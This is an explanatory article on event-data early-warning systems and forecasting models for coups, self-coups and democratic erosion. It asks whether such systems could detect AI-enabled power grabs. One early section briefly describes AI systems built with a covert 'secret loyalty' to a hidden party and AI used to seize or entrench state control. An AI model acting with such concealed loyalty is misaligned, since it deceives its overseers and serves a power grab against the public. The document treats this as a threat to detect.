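# Can early-warning systems built on event data detect AI-enabled power grabs or democratic erosion?

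## What is an event-data early-warning system, and what would it have to detect here?

An event-data early-warning system turns news reports into coded records of political events to estimate, at regular intervals, the risk of a crisis such as a coup, a civil war or the end of a democracy. It produces either a probability for each country or an alarm for every country above some threshold. Political scientists began collecting the records in the 1960s, and the US government has paid for much of the work since. A newer worry is that a small group might use artificial intelligence to take control of a state, or to make an existing hold on one very hard to break. Nobody designed the older systems to detect this. Whether they could still give warning of it depends on what they record, what their builders trained them to predict and how fast they work.

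### What a warning can rest on

Event data are records of who did what to whom, where and when, coded from news or other reports by people or software. If a newspaper reports that teachers marched on the education ministry in a capital city on Tuesday, the coder records a source (teachers), an action (protest), a target (the government), a place and a date, and discards the rest of the story. The fixed list of event types, actors and contexts that the coder uses to sort reports is called the event ontology. Many modern datasets share an ontology called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has 20 top-level categories, such as "Protest" and "Make Statement", and over 200 categories in all (Beieler 2016, *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset*).

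One sentence of news often yields several records. In *A Practical Guide to Current Developments in Event Data* (2017), the political scientist Philip Schrodt, who wrote some of the main coding programs, gives the example of a 2007 newspaper report that Iraqi leaders had criticized Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants. The software recorded two events, the Iraqi government criticizing Turkey and Turkey striking Kurdish rebels. Analysts add up such records, for instance into weekly counts of protests against a government, and feed the counts to a statistical model.

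Other forecasts use no event data. They estimate risk from structural indicators, which are slow-moving country traits such as regime type or infant mortality. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) forecast instability one and two years ahead from three inputs: type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last bout of instability. Infant mortality is a proxy for living standards and how well a state works. Such traits barely change from one year to the next, so a model that uses only them picks out nearly the same countries in December as in January. It helps a government identify which countries are at risk but hardly helps it identify the months when the risk is highest.

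An expert-coded index is a score, usually annual, based on the judgments of country experts. The best-known one for democracy comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks scholars and other specialists questions such as how often a government complies with high-court rulings it dislikes, and combines their answers in a statistical model. It also sorts countries into four classes: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. A country's fall to a less democratic class is an adverse regime transition. Experts can notice changes that don't make the news, such as a court that has quietly stopped ruling against the president. But the scores come out once a year, for the year before. Forecasters also use them both as evidence and as the outcome to predict, so a forecast of an adverse regime transition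 is in effect a forecast of what V-Dem's experts will later conclude.

Schrodt argues for event data because structural indicators change too slowly to give early warning and social media changes too quickly. Schrodt estimates that social media gives at best six to twenty-four hours' notice of protests and similar collective action. Newsworthy events fall in between. Schrodt builds event-data systems and so has a stake in this argument, which fits wars and crises best, because something newsworthy happens most days. It less clearly applies to slow legal change. A system can also combine structural indicators with events. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) sets up the general forecasting problem with both static inputs, such as population, and dynamic ones, such as last week's event counts.

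Charles McClelland started the World Event/Interaction Survey in the 1960s, and Edward Azar followed with the Conflict and Peace Data Bank. Both relied on people to read news reports and code the events by hand. According to Schrodt, an official at the US National Security Council tried and failed in the 1980s to get hand-coded data in near real time. In the 1990s, the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS) automated the coding by looking up the nouns and verb phrases of wire-service stories in dictionaries. A second line of work began in 1994 with the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics who consulted for the CIA. Vice President Al Gore had wanted the group assembled, according to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001). The group later became the Political Instability Task Force, whose best-known model uses structural indicators. From 2007, DARPA, the Pentagon's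 research agency, funded the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which combined machine-coded events with forecasting models, at first for 27 countries in Asia. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) then made machine-coded data on the world's news available to anyone. It took in more than 96 million articles in the first half of 2023 alone, according to *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026). ViEWS, a forecasting project that began at Uppsala University, has issued monthly predictions of armed conflict since 2018. POLECAT has replaced ICEWS and covers seven languages and over a thousand sources, according to the *POLECAT Documentation*.

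### The targets

Whoever builds a system has to fix its target in advance, and "power grab" is a loose enough phrase to cover several.

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which justifies each part of it. "Illegal" excludes lawful pressure, such as a general publicly advising a prime minister to step down. The limit to state elites excludes rebels, crowds and invading armies. "Overt" excludes plots and rumors, partly because large news outlets often miss them and partly because governments make them up to justify repression. An attempt counts as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Mali had a coup in March 2012, when army officers overthrew an elected government.

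Excluding plots makes the dataset cleaner, but it also removes the weeks when a warning would be most useful. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes plots. Of the 1,161 events it lists from 1945 to early 2026, 281 are conspiracies that never became attempts. Open attempts enter the data almost immediately. Powell and Thyne, who keep a running list, added a tentative entry for Niger on August 29, 2026, the day of the attempt.

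A self-coup is an attempt by a sitting leader to take powers unlawfully, for example by suspending the legislature. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their coup dataset because the executive is the perpetrator rather than the victim, and they struck 52 such cases from their list of candidates. A model trained on their data would therefore treat Fujimori's move as a non-event, and users of its coup forecasts should know that they don't cover self-coups.

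Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and other checks, usually by elected incumbents, so it has no single date. Turkey is the standard example. Somer (2025) writes in *A Long Battle* that governments under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan have taken the country from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy since 2002, mainly by capturing parliament. Some of the steps are easy to date. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, lists a 2004 change to the penal code that exposed journalists to prosecution, a 2010 referendum that let the president name fourteen of seventeen Constitutional Court judges, and a 2014 law after which more than three thousand judges lost their posts within six months.

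The main form of democratic erosion is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes checks step by step, often by legal means. Erosion also includes, for instance, the slow rigging of elections through harassment and rule changes. Bermeo counts Turkey as a case of executive aggrandizement, but Ecuador under Rafael Correa is a more compact example. In 2007 Correa asked voters to approve an assembly that would write a new constitution, and 82 percent did. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions. Voters approved the constitution in 2008, and new rules on party licensing, electoral districts and seats followed. In December 2015 the legislature, by then dominated by Correa's party, voted to abolish presidential term limits. Nearly every step involved a vote. Goldsmith distinguishes self-coups from this kind of incremental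 takeover by their suddenness and illegality, but concedes that the two overlap. Careful coders could disagree about which category the closing of Ecuador's Congress belongs in.

An AI-enabled power grab is a small group's use of AI to seize or entrench control of a state, whether by coup or by removing checks. It is distinguished by its means, so it overlaps with the other categories. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, interviews a researcher who distinguishes a military coup with AI in the ranks, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. Three mechanisms recur in this discussion: singular loyalty (AI systems are openly built to obey one leader or a few), secret loyalty (an AI system is covertly disposed to serve someone other than those it appears to serve)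 and exclusive access (only a few people can use the most capable systems).

No AI-enabled power grab has been completed, so any claim about how well a system would detect one is an inference from mechanisms or from the closest historical cases. For coups, self-coups and democratic erosion, forecasters can count past episodes and check their models against them.

### Scoring the alarms

As an invented example of how the scores work, suppose a system monitors 100 countries for a year and raises an alarm for 16 of them. Five countries then have a coup.

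| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| No alarm | 1 | 83 | 84 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Suppose a system covers 100 cases over some period, the event occurs in 5 of them, and the system raises 16 alarms, 4 of which the event follows. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, 5 percent. Precision is the share of alarms followed by the event, 4 of 16, or 25 percent. Recall is the share of events preceded by an alarm, 4 of 5, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the event that triggered an alarm, 12 of 95, or about 13 percent.

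In this table, the system raises false alarms for 13 percent of the countries that stay stable, and three in four of its alarms are false. These two rates are easy to confuse, and published work does not always keep them apart. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, the Task Force's main article, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, defines false positives as the fraction of countries above the alarm line that stay stable, which is one minus precision. Accuracy is no better a guide, because this system is right about 87 countries and one that never raised an alarm would be right about 95.

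Most models rank countries by risk, and someone then chooses a cutoff and treats every country above it as an alarm. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but brings in more false alarms. Forecasters use two summary numbers to score the ranking across all cutoffs. The first, AUC-ROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at each cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen country with a coup ranks above a randomly chosen country without one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The second, AUC-PR, is the area under a plot of precision against recall. On this measure a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.05 in the table, so an AUC-PR of 0.3 can be a respectable result while an AUC-ROC of 0.6 is a poor one.

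AUC-ROC and AUC-PR diverge when events are rare. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 onsets of instability in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), a base rate of 1.9 percent. If the system in the table kept its 80 percent recall and 13 percent false-positive rate at that base rate, its AUC-ROC would not change, because AUC-ROC depends only on those two rates. Its precision would drop from 25 percent to about 11, because there would be fewer true cases to find and about as many false alarms. Its AUC-PR would therefore fall too.

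The historical data contain no cases of an AI-enabled power grab, so researchers can't use them to calculate a detector's recall, the share of real cases it catches. They could still run a candidate detector over past years and measure how often it raises false alarms.

### What has to go right

An event-data system can detect only what someone has recorded. Marches and columns of tanks get into the news, and so into the data. Plots often go unreported, and a secret loyalty in an AI system is meant to be hidden from outsiders.

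The model then has to distinguish events that signal a power grab or democratic erosion from those that don't. According to Bermeo, Erdoğan's parliament passed more than five hundred new laws in his first two years in office. A coder could have logged all of them without knowing which would matter to the courts ten years later.

Finally, the alarm has to come early enough for someone to act on it. For a sudden event, the relevant measure is lead time, the time between a warning and the event. Goldstone and colleagues used a lead time of two years. A gradual process has no such moment to count back from, so the relevant measure is detection delay, the time between the start of a change and the alarm. How much delay is tolerable depends on the target. An alarm one month after the start would have been very early in Ecuador, where the steps ran from 2007 to 2015, but useless in Peru, where Fujimori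 closed Congress in an evening.

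## How does a news report become a warning?

Suppose a wire service reports this from Norland, an invented country: "On Tuesday the information ministry banned the *Daily Lantern*, the largest opposition newspaper, for printing false reports about the president." Before that sentence can change anyone's estimate of Norland's risk, software has to turn it into a record, add the record to thousands of others and feed the totals to a statistical model. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) describes step by step how the software behind POLECAT turns a report into a record, so we can follow the Norland sentence through that system.

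### From a sentence to a record

The software first deletes datelines and drops financial news, roundups of several stories, and stories mainly about crime. The crime filter keeps muggings out of the data, but it might also remove a report on an opposition leader's fraud trial that reads like ordinary court news. The software also deletes sentences with a negated verb, so a report that a ministry did not ban a newspaper is not recorded as a ban. It then processes only about the first 1,024 characters of each story.

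For each event type in the ontology, a small language model that the team trained on a few hundred labeled stories then scores how likely the text is to report an event of that type. Older systems relied on dictionaries. A dictionary entry for "rolled into town" can't distinguish an aid convoy from an armored column, and people have to write every entry by hand. Translating 9,000 of CAMEO's English verb patterns into Arabic took fifteen students 750 hours. The language models find too many events, so the team publishes only records that score above the 90th percentile.

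The Norland sentence should score high for COERCE, POLECAT's event type for arrests, bans and seizures. Other classifiers then assign a mode (how the actor did it) and a context (why, or in what setting). Each mode has its own classifier, so this story could get both "ban" and "censor". It could also get the context "repression" and, because the ministry complained of false reports, "misinformation".

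The software identifies who did what to whom by putting plain-language questions to a question-answering model, which returns a phrase from the story. For a demonstration, the questions include "Who held a demonstration?" and "Who was the target of the demonstration?" The questions come in three rounds, and later ones include earlier answers. For Norland, the first round might return "the information ministry", and a later question would be whom the information ministry banned.

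The software then matches names to an offline copy of English Wikipedia with about seven million articles and places to Geonames, a database of place names. It works out the date by counting back from the day of publication to "Tuesday". Earlier systems generally used the publication date itself, which put many events a day or more late. Finally, it assigns each actor a broad role, such as government, military or civilian. The finished record looks roughly like this:

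| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Date | The Tuesday before publication |
| Actor | Information ministry (Norland, government) |
| Event type | COERCE |
| Mode | Ban, censor |
| Context | Repression, misinformation |
| Recipient | *Daily Lantern* (Norland, media) |
| Place | Norland, no town given |

Some real records are less usable. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) built a dataset from POLECAT records for January 2018 to July 2024, and filtering those records for quality made the dataset significantly smaller.

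### CAMEO and PLOVER

CAMEO, the older of the two main ontologies, arranges its codes as a tree. For example, code 14 covers protest, and code 1411 beneath it covers demonstrations for a change of leadership (Beieler 2016, *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*). Some codes can bear directly on democratic erosion. Code 104 covers demands for political reform, and the coding rules on the GDELT Cloud website put demands for a new constitution or electoral law under 1044. CAMEO's Yield category covers governments that give in to demands. But CAMEO has no obvious code for a government that rewrites the constitution on its own initiative, since that government is neither demanding nor yielding.

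PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records), which POLECAT uses, keeps CAMEO's broad categories and moves the detail into modes and contexts. Its designers expected people and software to apply it more consistently than CAMEO's roughly 250 numbered codes, according to the Open Event Data Alliance's introduction to the ontology, *PLOVER*. They dropped CAMEO's categories for public statements and appeals, and split Yield into CONCEDE, for concessions in words, and RETREAT, for concessions in deeds. Schrodt's *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (2023) lists the current 16 event types, down from 18 in an earlier version. They are shown below with the modes for which Halterman and colleagues trained classifiers.

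| Type | What it covers | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | Stating an intention to cooperate | None |
| CONSULT | Meeting or talking | Visit, phone, multilateral, third party |
| SUPPORT | Diplomatic cooperation | None |
| CONCEDE | Yielding in words | None |
| COOPERATE | Material cooperation | None |
| AID | Giving aid | None |
| RETREAT | Yielding in deeds | Withdraw, release, return, disarm, ceasefire, access, resign |
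| REQUEST | Asking or demanding | Assist, change, meet, yield |
| ACCUSE | Criticizing or investigating | Allege, disapprove, investigate |
| REJECT | Refusing | Assist, change, meet, yield |
| THREATEN | Threatening | Arrest, ban, expel, relations, restrict, territory, violence |
| PROTEST | Protesting | Demonstration, riot, strike, hunger strike, boycott, obstruction |
| SANCTION | Reducing relations or penalizing | Convict, discontinue, expel, withdraw |
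| MOBILIZE | Readying forces | Troops, police, militia, weapons |
| COERCE | Using official power against someone | Arrest, ban, censor, curfew, deport, martial law, misinformation, restrict, seize, withhold |
| ASSAULT | Using violence | Abduct, assassinate, explosives, torture and ten others |

Event types describe acts and their stages, whatever the subject. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), which tests language models as coders, gives the example of an Algerian hunger strike. The striker's announcement is coded as THREATEN, the strike as PROTEST and its end as YIELD, a label in the version of PLOVER that the paper uses.

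Nearly all the types also describe one party acting on another, which suits diplomacy and war, the subjects for which political scientists first built event data. The list has no type for passing a law. The contexts could make up for some of this, since Schrodt's list includes "legislative", "executive", "political institutions" and "pro-autocracy". If software assigned "pro-autocracy" reliably, an analyst could count the records that carry it. However, Halterman and colleagues report test results for 25 contexts, and neither "pro-autocracy" nor "political institutions" is among them, so the software of early 2023 may not have assigned either one. The software also assigns contexts only to stories in which it has already found an event.

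### Three sentences coded by hand

The *Daily Lantern* ban is easy to code because PLOVER has a type and two modes for it. But the record doesn't include the fact that the paper was the country's largest opposition newspaper, and a ban on a fringe tabloid would produce the same record. The ban also gets a single date, although it may last for years. If the government closes one paper each spring until none is left, the data will show a few isolated acts of coercion, with no record that the last one ended the independent press.

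A news report of a court-packing law might read: "Norland's parliament voted on Thursday to add six seats to the Constitutional Court, which the president will fill by June." Parliament is the actor, but it is hard to name a recipient, because the court hasn't been arrested, threatened or refused anything. A coder who insisted on assigning an event type might choose SUPPORT, with the president as the recipient, and the data would record the removal of a check on the president as cooperation. A stricter coder would record nothing, so the software would never assign the contexts "legal" and "legislative", which fit the story best. If lawyers march against the law on Friday, their march becomes a PROTEST record, so the data may include the protest but not the law that caused it.

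The third sentence concerns AI: "The interior ministry on Friday gave the president's office sole control of the AI system that assigns police patrols." The nearest event type is COOPERATE, and "technology", one of the 25 tested contexts, would probably fit. Both parties are part of Norland's government, so an analyst who counts what the government does to its opponents would leave the record out, and one who counts cooperation would include it with road-building agreements. No field records that the control is "sole", which is the most important detail. The software might code any of these sentences differently, but it has to choose from the same lists.

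Researchers can write new lists of event types, and this now takes much less work. Halterman and colleagues set out to reproduce a hand-coded dataset of political violence in Pakistan that has its own 12 event types. They trained a classifier on 1,000 labeled events in about five minutes and wrote the new questions about actors and places in under an hour. The classifier worked from short summaries rather than full news stories, which made the task easier, and it did poorly on some rare types. Adding a type for court packing looks feasible because past cases could supply examples. Adding one for handovers of government AI systems to one office would be harder because few reports exist to train on.

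### From records to an alarm

If forty newspapers carry the *Daily Lantern* story, a careless count shows forty bans. POLECAT's software codes whole stories instead of single sentences, which prevents repeats within a story but not across outlets. GDELT can also record one event many times, because it creates a row for each pair of actors and each event code. Meetings are especially prone to this, and according to Beieler a meeting of three actors would typically produce nine events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), a study of 22 conflict zones, therefore counted distinct article addresses instead of GDELT rows. An analyst can remove duplicates by keeping one record for each combination of date, actor, recipient and type. But if the analyst identifies actors only by broad roles such as "government" and "media", two newspaper bans on the same day merge into one record.

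The analyst then adds up the records by country and month. *ICEWS Event Aggregations*, by Lautenschlager, Shellman and Ward, provides ready-made series of these totals for ICEWS. Many analysts first merge the event types into four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. Beieler cites earlier work by Schrodt in which these four classes were enough for accurate forecasts. In PLOVER's version, COERCE, PROTEST, MOBILIZE and ASSAULT all count as material conflict, so the newspaper ban, a street march and a car bomb each add one to the same total.

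The forecaster also needs a list of past outcomes to fit a model. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, records whether each of several large-scale events occurred in each country and month. Fitting the model identifies which event counts tended to come before those outcomes. A model fitted to a list that omits democratic erosion cannot forecast it, just as one fitted to Powell and Thyne's list cannot forecast self-coups.

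A simple model of this kind is logistic regression, which turns counts into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster estimates the chance *p* of a crisis in the next three months from one input, the month's number of material-conflict records *n*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −5 + 0.01*n*

In a month with 120 such records, *z* is −3.8 and the chance of a crisis is 2.19 percent. The newspaper ban raises the count to 121 and the chance to 2.21 percent. If the ban then sets off marches, arrests and clashes that add 150 more records, *z* rises to −2.29 and the chance to 9.2 percent. With a cutoff of 5 percent, the model raises an alarm only after the unrest. If nobody marches, perhaps because people are afraid, the model gives Norland almost the same risk as before. Real models use many more inputs, and a forecaster could give bans and censorship their own column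 and weight. That would help with the *Daily Lantern*, but not with the court law, which may have left no record to count.

Forecasters have to choose the cutoff separately, because the data do not determine it. Some also require that the model has been accurate in the past. Machine Learning for Peace, a University of Pennsylvania project, highlights a prediction only if the event would be large and the model behind it has a high accuracy score. Its January update, DevLab@Penn's *Semi-Weekly MLP Data Update* (2025), refreshed data and forecasts for 14 countries but forecast major events for only four: Turkey, El Salvador, Malaysia and Pakistan.

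### ICEWS, POLECAT, GDELT and ACLED

Four datasets supply most of the events in this literature. Software codes the events in ICEWS, POLECAT and GDELT, which cover many kinds of political interaction. Trained researchers code the events in ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which covers a narrower range.

| | ICEWS | POLECAT | GDELT | ACLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Software | Software | Software | People |
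| Ontology | CAMEO | PLOVER | CAMEO | Its own, with 6 types and 25 subtypes |
| Sources | News from the commercial archive Factiva | Over 1,000 news sources in seven languages | Online news worldwide, with a strong bias toward English | News, partner organizations and local networks, in over 75 languages |
| Updates | Ended in 2023 | Hourly coding, weekly release | Every 15 minutes | Weekly |
| Scope | Cooperation and conflict, most heavily in Asia | Cooperation and conflict | Cooperation and conflict | Political violence, demonstrations and selected other events |

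ACLED's coders can read a story in context, and they follow strict rules against double counting. If rebels fight government troops for a town and shell it on the same day, ACLED records one battle. But most legal changes fall outside its six event types, which are battles, protests, riots, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, and strategic developments. According to ACLED's codebook, a protest requires at least three people demonstrating in person, and a parliamentary walkout does not count. ACLED would record a rally against the court-packing law but not the law itself.

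Even a coup has no category of its own in ACLED. It goes under "Other", a subtype of strategic developments that also includes discoveries of mass graves. According to the codebook, ACLED does not collect strategic developments in a way that allows comparison between countries, so they are unsuitable for counting coups worldwide. Some smaller projects, such as the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, do record legal and institutional steps. Its codebook, Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7 Fall2025* (2025), added event categories from research on how autocrats consolidate power.

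One of the four, ICEWS, no longer produces data. Its public record runs from 1996 to March 2023, and POLECAT replaced it the following month. A forecaster who trained a model on ICEWS would have to retrain it for POLECAT, because PLOVER's types don't match CAMEO's codes one for one and the new software finds some events far more often. MOBILIZE, for instance, is rare in ICEWS and fairly common in POLECAT. When police break up a protest, the newer classifiers infer that they must first have been sent there, while dictionary-based software records this only if the report mentions it.

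The CIA funds POLECAT through the Political Instability Task Force. The *POLECAT Documentation* describes weekly releases with no end date, but this does not confirm that they continued through 2026. US government users can read the news stories behind each record, but copyright prevents everyone else from seeing them. If the US government were under suspicion, the people best able to check POLECAT's records would be working for it.

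Google has supported GDELT and hosts the data on its BigQuery service. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* used GDELT data through February 2026, and the GDELT Project (2026) was still publishing reports on media trends in July.

ACLED was also active in 2026. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) describes it as the only human-coded global conflict dataset with weekly updates, as far as its authors know. ACLED's coverage depends on outside organizations, some of which rely on government money. On March 6, 2025, it lost a partner to cuts at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. That partner had supplied about 20 percent of ACLED's events in Nigeria. ACLED built local networks to replace it and published the missing data for March to September 2025 in March 2026. In June 2025, ACLED also lost a partner in Benin whose region had accounted for about 65 percent of events there,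 and its list of known data gaps still shows that gap as open.

New sources also distort the counts. When a local network in Somalia began reporting to ACLED in June 2025, the number of events recorded each week rose by about 50 percent. A model using the raw counts would have treated the increase as a surge in violence.

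## How well have forecasts of coups and instability done?

The best-known model for forecasting political instability uses no event data, so shifts in news coverage cannot distort it. Goldstone and colleagues built it for the Political Instability Task Force from four structural indicators. They reported that, two years ahead, it separated countries that would become unstable from those that would not with over 80 percent accuracy. Later forecasters have used it as a benchmark, but its real-world record is considerably weaker than that figure suggests.

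### The Task Force model

Goldstone and colleagues count civil wars, genocides and adverse regime changes as instability. An adverse regime change is usually a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A government that removes checks over ten years may therefore never enter the Task Force's list. By contrast, V-Dem's adverse regime transition, which other forecasters try to predict, is a drop to a lower class at any speed. The Task Force also leaves out some abrupt seizures of power, because it merges overlapping crises in one country into a single episode. Peru has one episode from March 1982 to April 1997. Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, within that episode, so the closure does not count as a new event for the model to forecast.

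The four inputs are regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighboring states have major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type matters most. Goldstone and colleagues sort governments into five classes by how openly they choose the chief executive and how freely people can compete in politics. The riskiest class is partial democracy with factionalism, in which hostile blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The odds of instability in this class were about 37 times those in full autocracies, which had the lowest risk. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies.

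The 80 percent figure comes from a design that medical researchers use for rare diseases, in which they compare patients with a few similar healthy people instead of the whole population. For example, if a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, Goldstone and colleagues randomly picked three countries in the region that had no instability from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. Repeating this for every usable onset gave them 117 onsets and 351 controls. They set the cutoff so that the model made errors at about the same rate in both groups. The model classified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the controls correctly.

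This is a sensible way to find risk factors, and comparing only countries in the same region makes the task harder, because a model can't score well just by telling Chad from Norway. But the design makes the model look far more useful for giving warnings than it would be in practice. Among the tenth of the sample that the model rated riskiest, 87 percent went on to instability, but one case in four in the sample is an onset, against about one in fifty among all country-years. The controls were also unusually calm countries, because the sample left out those that would run into trouble within a few years, which a government analyst could not have known at the time.

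Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the model from earlier data and ranked every country that was not already in crisis. Of the 21 onsets, 18 came in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth, a recall of 86 percent. But that fifth also contained 233 country-years with no onset, so precision was 7 percent. An analyst using the model would have had about 25 warnings a year, fewer than two of them right. In the riskiest tenth, about 11 percent went on to instability, compared with 87 percent in the matched sample.

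Even this test was not fully independent, because Goldstone and colleagues chose the four indicators after examining the whole period through 2003, although the imaginary analyst used only earlier data to weight them. Four onsets were added to the list only after the indicators were chosen, and the model placed three of them in the riskiest fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are very few.

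The model also does little to predict when instability will start. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before each onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75 percent, so the model is measuring a country's persistent risk.

### After 2004

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested the same model across different periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It peaked in 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 may explain part of the decline, because they struck autocracies, which the model tends to rate as safer than partial democracies, but Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the uprisings alone do not account for it. They also found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings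 and armed conflict, so the weakness is not limited to the Task Force's four indicators.

Their explanation is that the causes of instability change over time. If so, accurate forecasts in one decade are weak evidence that forecasts will be accurate in the next. They would be even weaker evidence that forecasters could predict a seizure of power by means nobody has used before, though this is an inference because no forecaster has such a case to test.

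Baillie and colleagues give a better idea of what such a model can do. They could not keep running the original because nobody has updated its measure of discrimination since 2009, so they built their three-input model from one set of years and tested it on another. For forecasts one year ahead, its AUC-PR was 0.108, about five times what random ranking would score given the base rate of about 0.02. Separate models for each type of instability did poorly because there were too few cases to learn from. Their data for 1976 to 2017 contain 109 onsets, of which about 46 involved an adverse regime change.

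### Five countries to watch in 2014

Researchers can adjust a model until it does well on past data, but they can't change a forecast after delivering it. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) presents a forecast for April through September that was delivered to the Task Force on May 8, 2014. It covers any change of national leader that breaks the country's own rules, whether by coup, revolt or assassination. Coups made up 35 percent of past cases and mass protests 38 percent. Self-coups are excluded because the leader stays in power.

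Beger and colleagues' model has two parts. One estimates whether a country is at risk, mostly from traits that change slowly, such as income per person. The other estimates how soon a change might come, largely from monthly ICEWS counts of protests, threats and clashes. They built seven versions on different themes and combined them, giving the most weight to those that had predicted well and differed from the rest. The version based on unrest spreading from neighboring countries got 68 percent of the weight. They had only 45 irregular changes to learn from, between March 2001 and March 2014.

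The table shows the five countries at the top of their list.

| Country | Forecast chance | What happened from April to September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28% | Petro Poroshenko won the presidential election in May and took office in June |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% | Prime Minister Vjekoslav Bevanda stayed in office |
| Yemen | 10% | Houthi rebels took the capital in September and the prime minister resigned, but President Hadi stayed |
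| Egypt | 7% | Abdel Fattah el-Sisi won an election and replaced the interim president in June |
| Thailand | 6% | A court removed Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra on May 7, and the army seized power on May 22 |

Only Thailand clearly had an irregular change of leader. The five probabilities add up to 0.70, so if they were accurate we should expect about one hit among these countries, and there was one. We can't conclude much more than that from a single six-month window. The hit also needs a caveat, because the court ruling came a day before the forecasters delivered their report, which discusses it. However, the 6 percent itself came from data through March, and the army's coup came two weeks after delivery.

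Ukraine topped the list partly because of a crisis that had already brought down its president, Viktor Yanukovych, in February 2014. The model had tracked that crisis well, with its estimate for Ukraine rising tenfold between November 2013 and Yanukovych's flight as the protests grew. It did less well on Burkina Faso, where Blaise Compaoré, president for 27 years, resigned amid mass protests on October 31, 2014, a month after the forecast window closed. Burkina Faso was not among the 20 countries that Beger and colleagues had listed as riskiest, but it ranked first in their next forecasts, for January to June 2015.

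By January 2015, Yemen's rebels had held the capital for months and President Hadi was about to resign, yet the country had dropped from third to 33rd in the forecast ranking. *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), a post on the forecasters' blog Predictive Heuristics, examines the drop. Big protests in August had lifted Yemen to ninth in the September ranking, after which it slid back. The forecasters also found that Yemen ranked high only with the previous year's data and models. For 2015 they had added data from the 1990s, when ICEWS drew on far fewer news stories, and this forced them to drop some variables and adjust for the total volume of events. They had also replaced some suspicious estimates of the share of Yemenis excluded from power, which seemed to be an artifact of how missing years had been filled in. Yemen's estimated risk fell with the better figures, so the 2014 model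 had been right about Yemen partly because of bad data.

Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that they issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks into each window. Precision was a bigger problem than speed. In the blog post, the group put its models' AUC-ROC in the high 0.8s but conceded that it was "just starting to scratch the surface when it comes to precision."

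### Coups

The same forecasters then narrowed their target to coup attempts. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) estimated the risk of an attempt in 161 countries, using inputs such as the leader's time in office, the type of government, economic growth and infant mortality. Burundi had the highest risk, at 12 percent, and Turkey's was 10 percent. They also checked how the method would have ranked Turkey before its failed coup of July 2016. It would have ranked Turkey 26th for that year, which is high enough for a watch list but too low to suggest that a coup was likely.

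Ward and Beger's model implied about five coup attempts worldwide in 2017, which they warned was probably too many. Coups had become rarer since 2001, but the model was trained on data from decades when they were common. Bowlsby and colleagues identified the same problem in the Task Force model. Conversely, a model trained on data from a quiet decade would forecast too few coups.

A later version included scores. Predictive Heuristics used random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, to make test forecasts for each year from 2010 to 2019.

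| What the model forecast | AUC-PR | Share of country-years (base rate) | AUC-ROC | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, whatever the result | 0.047 | 1.2% | 0.81 | 18 |
| Only attempts that succeeded | 0.043 | 0.7% | 0.78 | 10 |
| Only attempts that failed | 0.021 | 0.6% | 0.80 | 9 |

For all coup attempts together, the AUC-PR is about four times what chance would give, but average precision is still under 5 percent, so roughly one alarm in twenty is correct.

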